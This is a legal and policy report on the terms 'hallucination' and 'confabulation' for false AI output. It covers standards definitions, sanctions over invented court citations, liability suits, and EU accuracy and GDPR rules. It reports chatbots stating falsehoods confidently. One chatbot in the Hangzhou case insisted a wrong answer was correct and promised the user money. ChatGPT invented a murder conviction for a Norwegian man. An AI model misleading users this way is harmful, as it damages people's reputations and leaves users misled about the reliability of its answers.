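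AI companies also publish their own rates. OpenAI reported 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra when it released the model in September 2026, while Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for the same model at maximum effort. The tests differ, so the figures do not necessarily conflict. Both tests showed a large improvement over the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 12.2% on OpenAI's test and 92% on Artificial Analysis's independent test.

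OpenAI has published too little for outsiders to explain the gap. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the company's figure for Astra on the announcement page changed from 4.2% to 2% and then back. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told her that the technical documentation did not even give the number of test items.

### Objections to both words

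Psychiatrists objected to "hallucination" soon after ChatGPT made it popular. According to *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (Gultekin-Várkonyi, 2026), Robin Emsley argued in 2023 that the word was a misnomer that treated a machine like a person. He preferred "fabrications" and "falsifications".

Søren Dinesen Østergaard and Kristoffer Nielbo of Aarhus University made two further objections in the same year. In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception without an outside stimulus. A language model has no perceptions, and its errors do have a stimulus, since it responds to a prompt using its training data. They also thought the word could add to the stigma of mental illness by linking patients' symptoms with a machine's mistakes.

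The 2022 survey's explanation does not fully answer the point about perception. The explanation is based on how convincing the text is to a reader, but in psychiatry it is usually the person hallucinating who is convinced.

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater proposed a different word in "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024). They used "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, for speech by somebody who does not care whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. They argued that a language model produces true and false sentences by the same process of predicting likely words. A word like "hallucination", which suggests a special fault, might lead people to expect a repair for it.

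NIST similarly describes confabulations as "a natural result of the way generative models are designed", because the models imitate the statistical patterns of their training data and their output may or may not be true.

Recent test results make the strong version of the philosophers' argument harder to defend. One model guessed on 4% of the questions it could not answer correctly and another on about 69%, which would be surprising if models had no sensitivity at all to whether an answer was likely to be right. Hicks and his colleagues could reply that training has changed when a model declines to answer but has not given it any concern for truth. That may be so, but the change in behaviour still matters to users. "Bullshit" also describes an attitude, so it still compares models with people, and legislators are unlikely to adopt it.

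"Confabulation" comes from medicine too. A patient with brain damage who cannot remember yesterday may describe a trip to the seaside that never happened and believe the story. In some ways the word fits a chatbot better than "hallucination", since it refers to false statements rather than false perceptions and does not imply an intention to deceive. Gultekin-Várkonyi, who teaches law at the University of Szeged, uses it for the false output of legal AI tools, although she keeps "hallucination" in her paper's title.

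But the medical term covers only errors that arise because a memory is missing or cannot be retrieved, and Kim and colleagues argue that this describes only one type of hallucination. To tell the types apart, they ask a model the same question in about ten wordings. If any version produces the right answer, they call the original error a "semantic illusion". They take the name from a well-known trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. If every version produces a confident wrong answer, they call the error a confabulation.

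The distinction matters in practice because the tested methods corrected semantic illusions far more easily than confabulations. The label also depends on how many wordings the tester tries, since an eleventh might bring out the right answer.

Other researchers give "confabulation" a different technical meaning. In a 2024 paper in Nature, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used it for wrong answers that are arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to generate them. Kim and colleagues use it for answers that stay wrong, whether or not they change. Yarin Gal of the University of Oxford co-wrote both papers. A drafter who chooses "confabulation" for its precision therefore has to pick from at least three technical meanings, including NIST's.

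Hicks and his colleagues also rejected "confabulation", because it implies that a model makes something up to fill a gap only when its answer is wrong. In their view, it does the same when its answer is right.

### The wordings of NIST, ISO and the Code

NIST does not directly explain why it chose "confabulation". The closest it comes is the footnote about commenters who considered "hallucination" and "fabrication" anthropomorphic. NIST does not mention the same objection to "confabulation" there, although that word also describes something people do. If NIST wanted to avoid comparing machines with people, it only partly succeeded. Because "confabulation" is less familiar, fewer readers would already have their own idea of what it meant, but this may or may not have influenced the choice.

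NIST defines "confabulation" twice in the same document, and the second definition is broader. In its list of risks, NIST defines it as the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead or deceive users. The longer description a few pages later also includes outputs that "diverge from the prompts or other input" or contradict what the system generated earlier in the same context.

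The short definition depends on whether output is true. The longer one also depends on whether output matches its source, the test that translation and summarisation researchers had used, and whether it is consistent within a conversation. A true fact that a summary adds to its source could therefore be a confabulation under the longer definition but not the short one. NIST also notes that false content is mainly a problem in text, because invention can be desirable in images, audio and video. Baker and Kanade's faces would fit that exception.

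The draft amendment to ISO's AI vocabulary (ISO/IEC, 2025) uses the word "hallucinations" when describing retrieval-augmented generation, a technique in which a system looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the user's question. According to the draft's free sample, this "helps to mitigate hallucinations of the AI systems". The word is not among the new definitions, so readers have to work out its meaning from the sentence.

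The sentence makes most sense if hallucinations are false statements about the world. Retrieval can reduce those by supplying facts, but it also gives the model a source that it might contradict. The online store that sells the draft summarises hallucination, in the store's words rather than ISO's, as a tendency to produce "content not directly grounded in source data", which is closer to the older research meaning. The draft can still change, so the final text may explain the term.

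The Code of Practice refers to a model's tendency to "hallucinate", to produce misinformation or to obscure sources of information. It doesn't define these terms, but listing them separately suggests that hallucinating is different from producing misinformation. The Code applies to models rather than the products built on them, so "hallucinate" refers to a general tendency, while NIST's "confabulation" refers to particular outputs.

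Two examples show how much these differences matter. The first is an invented reference. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a study of papers at major language-processing conferences, lists a 2024 conference paper that cited "Enhancing customer experience with ai-driven conversational agents", with six authors and a preprint number. The study classes the reference as hallucinated. Suppose a chatbot supplies such a reference without warning. The second is a misleading omission, in which an AI summary of a patient's record lists every medicine correctly but leaves out a penicillin allergy.

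| Wording | Invented reference | Omitted allergy |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's short definition | Yes | Doubtful |
| NIST's longer description | Yes | Arguably yes |
| ISO/IEC draft amendment | Probably | Unclear |
| Code of Practice, "hallucinate" | Yes, as a sign of the tendency | Probably not |
| Code of Practice, "misinformation" | Probably | Possibly |

The invented reference is easier to classify, because NIST mentions citations that purport to support a system's answer. It would be harder if the chatbot had added that the paper might not exist, because NIST's short definition requires the false content to be "confidently stated". Researchers who compare output only with a supplied source might also have trouble, since the user may not have supplied one. They would have to check the reference against library catalogues, and so compare the output with the world.

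The omitted allergy is harder to classify because every sentence in the summary is true. The summary could mislead a doctor, as NIST's short definition requires, but it is hard to point to any "erroneous or false content". One could argue that a summary implies it contains everything important, and that this implication is false. The omission fits NIST's longer description more easily, since a summary without the allergy arguably diverges from the record. NIST warns that a confabulated summary of patient information could lead doctors to a wrong diagnosis or treatment, but does not discuss omissions there.

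Research definitions have the same gap. Liu and colleagues count an output as a hallucination only if it contains at least one false claim, so a summariser could leave out every allergy and still have a hallucination rate of zero. The test from Artificial Analysis would not reveal these omissions either, because it scores answers to factual questions.

In the Code, "misinformation" fits an incomplete summary better than "hallucinate" does. NIST uses "misinformation" elsewhere in its document for content that is "false, inaccurate, or misleading", and an incomplete summary can mislead. But the AI Office might read the Code's word to mean only false information.

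Under the European Commission's text, signatories in doubtful cases should interpret in good faith the appendix that contains these words, considering the probability and severity of the harm and the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. A single missing allergy in one hospital would hardly meet that standard, however serious it was for the patient. If a widely used model regularly left allergies out of medical summaries, its developer would have a stronger reason to treat this as a possible source of systemic risk, whatever it called the failure.

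## What do courts mean by "hallucination"?

Courts deal with false AI output in two situations. Usually, a lawyer or someone representing themselves files a document that relies on court decisions an AI tool has invented or misdescribed. Much less often, somebody sues a company because its AI system gave them false information or made a false claim about them. In both, judges have mostly applied rules that predate chatbots and have rarely had to decide what a hallucination is.

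### Invented authorities in court filings

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca because a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, needed court decisions that would defeat this argument. His firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases, so he asked ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine. ChatGPT made up the decisions he wanted. Schwartz could not practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading any of the cases.

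Avianca replied in March 2023 that it could not find most of the cited cases. When the court ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions, the lawyers filed excerpts that ChatGPT had also written. One, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, started as a claim over a man's death and turned into a different passenger's complaint about an overbooked flight. The lawyers admitted where the cases had come from only on 25 May.

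In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel applied Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under this rule, lawyers who sign a filing certify that they have made reasonable inquiries and that their legal claims are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it. A fake decision is not existing law. Because Castel had raised the matter without a request from Avianca, he also had to find bad faith, and careless research alone would not have been enough. But LoDuca had made no inquiries and had lied about a holiday to get more time, and Schwartz had looked for *Varghese*, failed to find it and kept quiet.

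In June 2023, Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to jointly pay a $5,000 penalty. They also had to write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. Castel said the case would have looked quite different if they had told the truth soon after Avianca's reply. He called the decisions "fake", "bogus" and "non-existent", and never used the word "hallucination".

Other judges have since borrowed Castel's wording. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes a January ruling by Judge Linda Kevins of New York, who warned, in exactly the words Castel had used, of harm to judges "whose names are falsely invoked as authors of the bogus opinions".

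England's leading ruling came in June 2025. Frederick Ayinde had sued the London borough of Haringey for not giving him temporary housing while it reviewed its decision on his case. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that did not exist. She also wrote that the council had a duty to house him during the review, although under the statute it only "may" do so. When the council's solicitor asked for copies of the cases, Ayinde's lawyers replied by email, dismissing the problem as "cosmetic errors".

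At a first hearing, Mr Justice Ritchie ordered the barrister and the law centre that had hired her to pay the council £2,000 each. The barrister denied using AI, and Ritchie could not determine whether she had. He still found that putting fake cases in a court document was improper, wherever they came from.

A higher-ranking panel then considered the case together with a second one. In the second, Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and a related company. He had done legal research with AI tools, and his solicitor relied on it without checking it. Of the 45 citations they gave the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist. One invented decision bore the name of the judge handling the application.

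Dame Victoria Sharp (2025), giving the panel's judgment in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*, relied on the court's power to enforce lawyers' existing duties, including the duties to work competently and not to mislead the court. Lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments. Sharp compared this with a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's research.

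The panel concluded that Ayinde's barrister had either included fake cases deliberately or used AI and lied about it. Either would be contempt of court, which can lead to two years in prison. The panel decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was very junior and there were questions about her supervision, but warned that its decision was not a precedent. It referred her and the solicitors in both cases to their regulators.

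Sharp uses "hallucination" in the judgment only when quoting other people. In her own words, AI tools may make confident assertions that are untrue, cite sources that do not exist, or attribute passages to a genuine source that does not contain them. She also wrote that a lawyer who files false citations is likely to have broken professional rules whether the cause was unchecked AI "or otherwise". In an earlier case that involved no AI, an English barrister went to prison for 12 months, and was disbarred in 2008, for deliberately getting a fake authority put before a court.

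The leading American ruling of 2026 shows how the errors have changed. A trial court in Texas had ordered a lawyer and his firm to pay about $33,000 for filing a lawsuit without investigating it properly. On appeal, another lawyer at the firm filed a brief that contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements of law or fact. None of the 21 errors was an invented case. One error was a claim that an earlier court had reversed a penalty against a lawyer, when that court had upheld it.

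The lawyer in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* first told the appeal judges that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". She admitted using AI only when they asked her directly, and then said it had just helped her organise her arguments. The judges searched the case summaries on the free databases she had named and found none of the false quotations. Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod (2026) ordered her to pay $2,500 and wrote that the courts already had the powers they needed, because they could discipline lawyers for improper conduct and penalise abuse of the judicial process.

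Elrod, unlike Castel and Sharp, used "hallucination" freely. She quoted Judge Kevin Newsom's definition from a 2024 case, that an AI program hallucinates when it "generates facts that, well, just aren't true", or are not quite true. The penalty was for the lawyer's failure to check the brief and her evasive answers, and did not depend on this definition.

The appeal succeeded despite the false quotations. The same court had set aside the $33,000 order a month before it imposed a penalty over the brief. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who keeps a database of such cases, told AFP that some lawyers whose filings contain hallucinations still win because they are right on the merits.

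Other American courts imposed different penalties on similar grounds in 2026. A federal judge in Kansas found that several patent lawyers had broken a procedural rule by signing filings with fabricated and misrepresented legal authority, according to Bloomberg Law's *Patent Lawyers Sanctioned for AI-Made Errors in Overstock Suit* (2026). The Tenth Circuit Court of Appeals fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent its order to her home state's disciplinary authorities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026).

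The Ninth Circuit was stricter in *Lnu v. Blanche*, fining the lawyers $2,500 each and suspending them from practising before it for six months. It said lesser penalties might have been justified if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they asked to correct their filing. The legal-data company Vaquill (2026) quotes this passage and a similar one from *Fletcher*. What lawyers do after somebody spots the error may affect the penalty as much as the error itself.

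### Counting the cases

Charlotin started his database in April 2025 because he wanted to know whether hallucinations were a problem in legal work. By late November 2026 he had found 2,334 cases, as Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

*AI Hallucination Cases* counts decisions in which a court or tribunal discussed hallucinated material. Charlotin says a decision qualifies if the court found or implied that a party had relied on such material. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He does not try to count fake citations that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored.

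Many entries did not lead to a penalty, and most of the American ones do not involve lawyers. Vaquill analysed the 1,492 American entries in the database on 12 October 2026 and found that 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Of the entries involving lawyers, 116 recorded a professional sanction. The median payment, where there was one, was $3,000. Only 117 of these entries named the AI tool, so the database is of little use for comparing products.

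The number of new cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had recorded 117 for the fourth quarter by late November. He thinks the number fell mainly because AI models and tools have improved, and he told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered.

His explanation is plausible, but the figures are not enough to confirm it. Courts often rule months after a filing, and Charlotin may still find more decisions from recent months. Judges may also have stopped commenting on an error that no longer surprises them. Even with the decline, the four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, compared with 944 cases for all earlier years together. Elrod's statement in February that the problem was getting worse was reasonable.

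A smaller British collection, barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), has a similar mix of people. Of its entries, 64% concern people or companies without outside lawyers, 18% concern lawyers or their firms, and the rest are mixed or unclear. Lee warns that the collection includes disputed cases and does not show which group makes more errors.

Prosecutors and judges have made the same mistakes. In November 2026, the Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor had cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court in London, apparently taken from an AI answer to an internet search. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory", according to the extract in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). In July 2025, the American federal judge Julien Xavier Neals withdrew one of his opinions, which misdescribed rulings and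 contained invented quotations. Gultekin-Várkonyi gives the opinion as an example of confabulation. Rule 11 covers people who file papers with a court, so it could not have applied to him.

### Real cases cited for things they do not say

In everyday speech, a "hallucinated citation" usually means a citation to a case that does not exist. A definition limited to nonexistent cases would exclude every error in *Fletcher* and more than half of the 45 citations in *Al-Haroun*. Many of those citations referred to real decisions that did not contain the quoted words or support the argument.

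Charlotin records invented cases, false quotations and misrepresented cases separately. His entry for *Mata*, the case that made invented decisions famous, lists ten invented cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases.

Judges and regulators who have explained the word have mostly used broad wording. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, did so in a 2023 report that Sharp quoted. She also quoted two Canadian rulings from 2025, *Geismayr* and *Ko v. Li*. The table applies each explanation to three types of error.

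| Who explained the word | Meaning given | Invented case | False quotation from a real case | Real case misdescribed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solicitors Regulation Authority, 2023 | Highly plausible but incorrect results | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge Newsom, United States, 2024 | Facts that are untrue or not quite true | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Geismayr*, British Columbia, 2025 | False or misleading results | Yes | Yes | Yes |
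| *Ko v. Li*, Ontario, 2025 | Fake legal citations | Yes | Doubtful | Probably not |

The broad versions have a different problem, because they include misdescribed cases, and people misdescribed cases long before AI. In Sharp's judgment, for example, the summary of *Mata* reads as if Castel had fined the two lawyers and the firm $5,000 each, when he imposed one penalty on all three. Nobody has suggested that AI caused this mistake. An invented case is strong evidence that somebody used AI without checking, but a misdescribed one may be an ordinary mistake, an exaggeration or a fair disagreement about what the earlier court meant.

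The duty to check avoids this difficulty, since a lawyer has to represent the law accurately whatever caused the error. In *Ko v. Li*, the Ontario judge used "hallucinations" only for fake citations, but the lawyer's duties he described also included not citing cases for propositions that the cases do not support.

The difference matters more for legal research tools. Many of these use retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up real documents and so should do more to prevent invented cases than misread ones. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that these tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

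Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it was incorrect or if it wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. Their rates therefore do not show how often the tools invented a case, and a tool that cited only real cases could still have a high rate. The researchers tested the 2024 versions of the products, and both the products and the models behind them have changed since.

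Vendors' descriptions are a poor substitute for newer tests. According to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), Charlotin tracked how legal-technology companies described hallucinations in their marketing and concluded that most had overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly. If a vendor promises "hallucination-free" citations but means only that the cited cases exist, the promise could be true even if the tool misquotes them.

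In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit dealt with a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, a research tool from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters. Vaquill notes the court's warning that errors remain a risk even when a trusted legal provider supplies the tool. A lawyer who buys a specialised product still has a duty to check its output.

### Court rules, guidance and bills

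After *Mata*, some courts considered special rules for AI. The Fifth Circuit proposed requiring everyone who filed a document to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output for accuracy. It received 13 comments, many of which argued that existing rules already required accurate filings. The court dropped the proposal and published a reminder instead.

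The proposal referred to AI-generated text and its accuracy, so nobody would have had to define a hallucination. A 2026 change to one US state's court rules, which UNC Law Library quotes, is similar. It requires people who file documents to verify that the legal authorities they identify "exist and are accurately cited". The word "exist" covers invented cases. "Accurately cited" would cover a wrong reference and probably a false quotation, but it is less clear that it covers a correctly quoted case that does not support the argument.

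Senator Tom Umberg's California bill also describes the problem without relying on the word "hallucination". As introduced, it would require lawyers who use AI to take reasonable steps to verify and correct "inaccurate or fabricated content", according to the Daily Journal's summary. The newspaper used the informal word in its headline, *California bill would bar lawyers from filing AI-generated hallucinations* (2026). The reported duty covers more than invented citations, because "inaccurate" content would include a misdescribed case. It is also less absolute than the headline suggests, because a lawyer who took reasonable steps and still missed an error would not necessarily have broken it.

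Professional guidance uses the word more often, usually as an explanation. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) describes hallucinations as plausible answers with no basis in fact or reality, but the duties it discusses are the familiar ones of competence, supervision and honesty towards the court. Under the opinion, the amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task.

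Guidance for judges in England and Wales, updated in April 2025, lists the errors separately: made-up cases, citations and quotations, references to legislation that does not exist, and misleading information about the law. This list is more useful to a judge than a general definition because it shows what to look for.

Sharp concluded in *Ayinde* that guidance alone was not enough. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, has since set up a working group on AI in court documents. Ahmed and Akhter write in *Managing AI at the coalface* that the group will consider whether the procedural rules need to change.

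### False answers that harm someone

The lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for any fake case it cites, but when a chatbot gives a false answer directly to a member of the public, a court first has to decide whether anyone is responsible.

Air Canada argued in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but the airline's policy did not allow applications after travel. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, finding that it was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there.

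The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, a long-established ground for claims over careless false statements, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages plus interest and fees. The chatbot's answer had linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal reasoned that a customer has no reason to check one part of a company's website against another. It did not need to call the error a hallucination, and it did not establish what technology the chatbot used. Because the conversation took place in November 2022, the chatbot may well not have been a language model.

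In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court considered a false statement that ChatGPT had made about someone who was not using it. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. It answered that the plaintiffs were accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money, although the lawsuit had nothing to do with him. The journalist soon found that the claim was false and did not publish it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

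The court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, for three reasons. First, a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact. OpenAI warned users about errors, and ChatGPT had told this user that it could not open the document. Second, Walters had not shown fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing a system it knew could make false statements, but the court considered that accepting this argument would impose liability without fault. As a public figure, he also had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, which he could not do. Third, he had suffered no damage for which he could recover money.

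The court could rule on each of these grounds without deciding whether the answer was OpenAI's own statement. The result might be different for a private person who was dismissed because their employer believed a false accusation. That person would not have to meet the stricter test for public figures and could show a real loss, but the warnings to users would still count in OpenAI's favour.

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China also ruled for the company. In January 2026, Chinese media reported the case as the country's first on harm from an AI hallucination. A user had asked a chatbot about a university and received false information about one of its campuses. When he objected, the chatbot replied that the information was correct and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued the developer for 9,999 yuan.

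The court held that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot make a binding promise, and that the chatbot's words did not express the company's intention. It treated the chatbot as a service, so the user had to prove fault, which the stricter rules for defective products would not have required. A developer does not have to guarantee that every answer is accurate, but it must warn users clearly and take reasonable technical steps to reduce errors, and the company had done both.

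German courts have been more willing to treat automated output as the operator's own statement. In 2024, the Regional Court in Kiel ruled against a business-information website whose software had wrongly reported that a company was about to be struck off the commercial register for lack of assets. The court held the operator responsible because it had chosen to publish information without human checks, and a disclaimer in its terms did not protect it. The error came from automated data processing and did not involve generative AI.

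The Regional Court in Hamburg took a similar approach to a language model in September 2025. Grok, xAI's chatbot, had posted from its account on the social network X that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. Campact said it relied on donations. In a preliminary order, the court prohibited xAI from repeating the claim and held the company responsible as the operator of the account.

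The German rulings do not directly contradict the Georgia ruling. Walters wanted damages and had to prove fault, while a German court can order someone to stop making a false statement without finding that they were careless. Grok's statement was also public, whereas only one person saw ChatGPT's.

The cases give different weight to warnings. In Georgia and Hangzhou, warnings helped the defendant because the user had seen them and could check the answer. Warnings are a weaker defence when the false statement is about someone other than the user. Neither Walters nor the company in the Kiel case was the user who was warned, and people cannot check an answer that they do not know exists.

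## Does EU law require an AI system to tell the truth?

EU law contains no general duty to tell the truth, either for AI systems or for people, but it does require accuracy in particular areas. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires information about individuals to be accurate. Neither rule normally applies if a chatbot gives the wrong year for a treaty.

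The AI Act does not define "hallucination". The word is also absent from the articles on purpose and scope in AGORA's copy of the Act, and from Article 15, which covers accuracy. Anyone applying these provisions to hallucinations has to rely on more general words, mainly "accuracy" and "errors".

### Accuracy in high-risk systems

Article 15(1) requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider's instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The Commission must also encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods (European Commission, *Article 15*). The article does not define accuracy or set a minimum figure for it.

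When the European Commission proposed the AI Act, it accepted in its impact assessment that most companies would want their products to be accurate anyway, for commercial reasons. But it argued that a legal requirement would force companies to improve substandard products (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025, *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*).

In machine learning, accuracy usually means the share of cases that a system gets right. This suits a classifier, a program that sorts cases into fixed categories. If a bank tests a program on 1,000 past borrowers and it correctly predicts whether 920 of them repaid, its accuracy is 92%. The figure can mislead even for a classifier. If only 50 of the borrowers failed to repay, a program that predicted repayment for everybody would be 95% accurate but useless.

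Free text is much harder to score. A high-risk system might summarise applicants' files for a university, with 20 statements in each summary. If 99% of the statements were correct, the provider could truthfully declare that figure. But if errors were independent of one another, an evaluator who counted only summaries with no false statements would score the same system at about 82% (0.99^20), and nearly one applicant in five would have a false statement in their summary. Neither score would count omissions, and both might change if staff worded their requests differently from the testers.

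Harmonised standards, which the Commission originally wanted by April 2025, could settle some of these choices. Nolte and colleagues note that researchers mostly test models, whereas Article 15 applies to whole systems, which may include a search function, filters and a human reviewer. The standards will have to deal with this mismatch too.

Article 15(1) is probably a stronger basis for a complaint about hallucination than Article 15(4), which requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". An invented fact is an error in the ordinary sense, but Nolte and colleagues read Article 15(4) as a requirement to keep performance steady despite unintended disturbances, such as a hospital's new X-ray machine producing images in a different format. A language model can invent a fact without any such disturbance.

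The larger limit is that all of this applies only to high-risk systems, and not before December 2027. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, object that the law requires accuracy where there is already oversight, but not in everyday uses such as answering health questions or summarising legal documents. They also wrongly list evaluating CVs as an unregulated use, although Annex III covers recruitment tools.

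### General-purpose models and transparency

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) examined the duties for general-purpose models in Articles 53 and 55 and concluded that none of them requires truthful output either.

They wrote before the Code of Practice existed, but the Code's reference to a tendency to "hallucinate" adds no such requirement. Li and colleagues criticise the Code for omitting hallucination from its list of systemic risks. The list does omit it, but the appendix on sources of risk includes it. Li and colleagues also doubt that the amount of computation used in training is a good test of which models need the stricter rules, because a small model can mislead people just as easily as a large one.

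Article 50 requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and to mark synthetic content. As Wachter and colleagues point out, knowing that a machine wrote an answer does not tell the reader whether it is true. Many companies warn users that their chatbot makes mistakes, but Li and colleagues think these warnings protect the company more than they help the user. The rulings for the developers in Georgia and Hangzhou partly support this view, because the courts counted the warnings in the companies' favour.

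The AI Act also bans certain manipulative systems, but the ban depends on significant harm. An honest-sounding mistake about a train time would fall far below that threshold.

### False statements about individuals

The GDPR applies to false output about people whether or not the system is high-risk, and Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR in force. Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The organisation that controls the data must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Fines for breaking this principle can reach 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

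The GDPR covers personal data, which means information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. It protects people against the misuse of information about them and does not regulate the quality of information in general. It therefore applies when an AI system invents a criminal conviction for a named man, but not when it invents a chemical reaction.

The privacy group noyb has tested the principle against ChatGPT twice. Its first complaint, in Austria in April 2024, concerned a public figure's date of birth. ChatGPT repeatedly gave him a wrong date instead of responding that it did not have the information. According to The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024), noyb said OpenAI had refused to correct or erase the date on the grounds that correction was impossible. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that OpenAI said it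 could only block certain prompts.

In the second case, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had never been accused of a crime, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. Holmen does have three sons, and ChatGPT also named his home town correctly. The age gap it gave between the two boys was about the same as the gap between his own children. He complained to OpenAI and received a standard reply.

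On 20 March 2025, noyb (2025) filed a complaint on Holmen's behalf with Norway's data-protection authority, which applies the GDPR although Norway is not an EU member. noyb asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust its model to give accurate results about him, and to restrict the use of his data during the investigation. It also suggested a fine.

noyb treated OpenAI's own warning that output "may not always be accurate" as an admission that the model could not comply with the law. This is a strong reply to the idea that a disclaimer is enough, because the GDPR has no exception for organisations that announce their errors in advance. The complaint is weaker on what OpenAI should have done. "Every reasonable step" is not a guarantee of accuracy, and noyb moves quickly from the false answer to the conclusion that OpenAI had failed to take such steps.

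OpenAI could argue that it has since taken one. ChatGPT gained web search and stopped repeating the story when asked about Holmen, although the original conversation was still on the system at the time of the complaint.

noyb filed the complaint only against OpenAI's American company, arguing that the Irish subsidiary did not control the model and accusing the Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission, of "protection by inaction". By 30 June 2025, that regulator had become the lead authority anyway. noyb's case page has no entry since then and still lists the complaint as pending, one year and eight months after filing.

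The Irish regulator may also have to decide whether a hallucination about someone is personal data. Jansen and Meyerdierks (2026) argue in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. Holmen should succeed on that test, because he asked a factual question and got what looked like a biography. His case would be much weaker if he had asked for a crime story with himself as the villain.

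Even if a complaint succeeds, the correction may be hard to make. The right to correction assumes there is a record to correct, as Li and colleagues note, but a language model generates each answer afresh. An engineer can retrain the model, block a name or connect a search engine, but none of these is quite the same as changing a database entry. The model may also repeat the false answer when the question is worded differently.

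### A tenant's missed deadline

Suppose a tenant receives notice to leave her flat and asks a general chatbot how long she has to challenge it. The chatbot answers 60 days, but the law allows 30. She files her challenge on day 45, and the court rejects it as too late. The table covers the EU rules that might help her.

| Rule | Does it cover the wrong answer? |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | No. A general chatbot is not a high-risk system |
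| AI Act, Article 53 | No. The model's provider has to document the model, not ensure correct answers |
| AI Act, Article 55, and the Code of Practice | Hardly. They concern large-scale risks from the most advanced models |
| AI Act, Article 50 | No. It is enough that she knew she was using AI |
| GDPR, accuracy principle | Probably not, because the answer concerns the law and not her |
| Digital Services Act | Not as a single answer, though the service itself may have duties |
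| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Only if the company misled her about what the chatbot could do |
| Product Liability Directive | Probably not, since her loss is financial |

Article 15 would probably not apply to a specialised app for tenants either, because the entry on justice in Annex III covers tools for courts and dispute-resolution bodies, not tools for the people who appear before them.

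The GDPR answer would be less certain if she had given the chatbot the date of her notice and it had replied that her own deadline was 14 March, because that statement would be about her. The EU's Court of Justice held in *YS* (2014) that a legal analysis of someone's situation is not in itself personal data, although in 2017 it took a broader view of examiners' comments on a candidate's answers. If the date the chatbot gave her did count as personal data, she could demand a correction, but that would be of little use after the deadline had passed.

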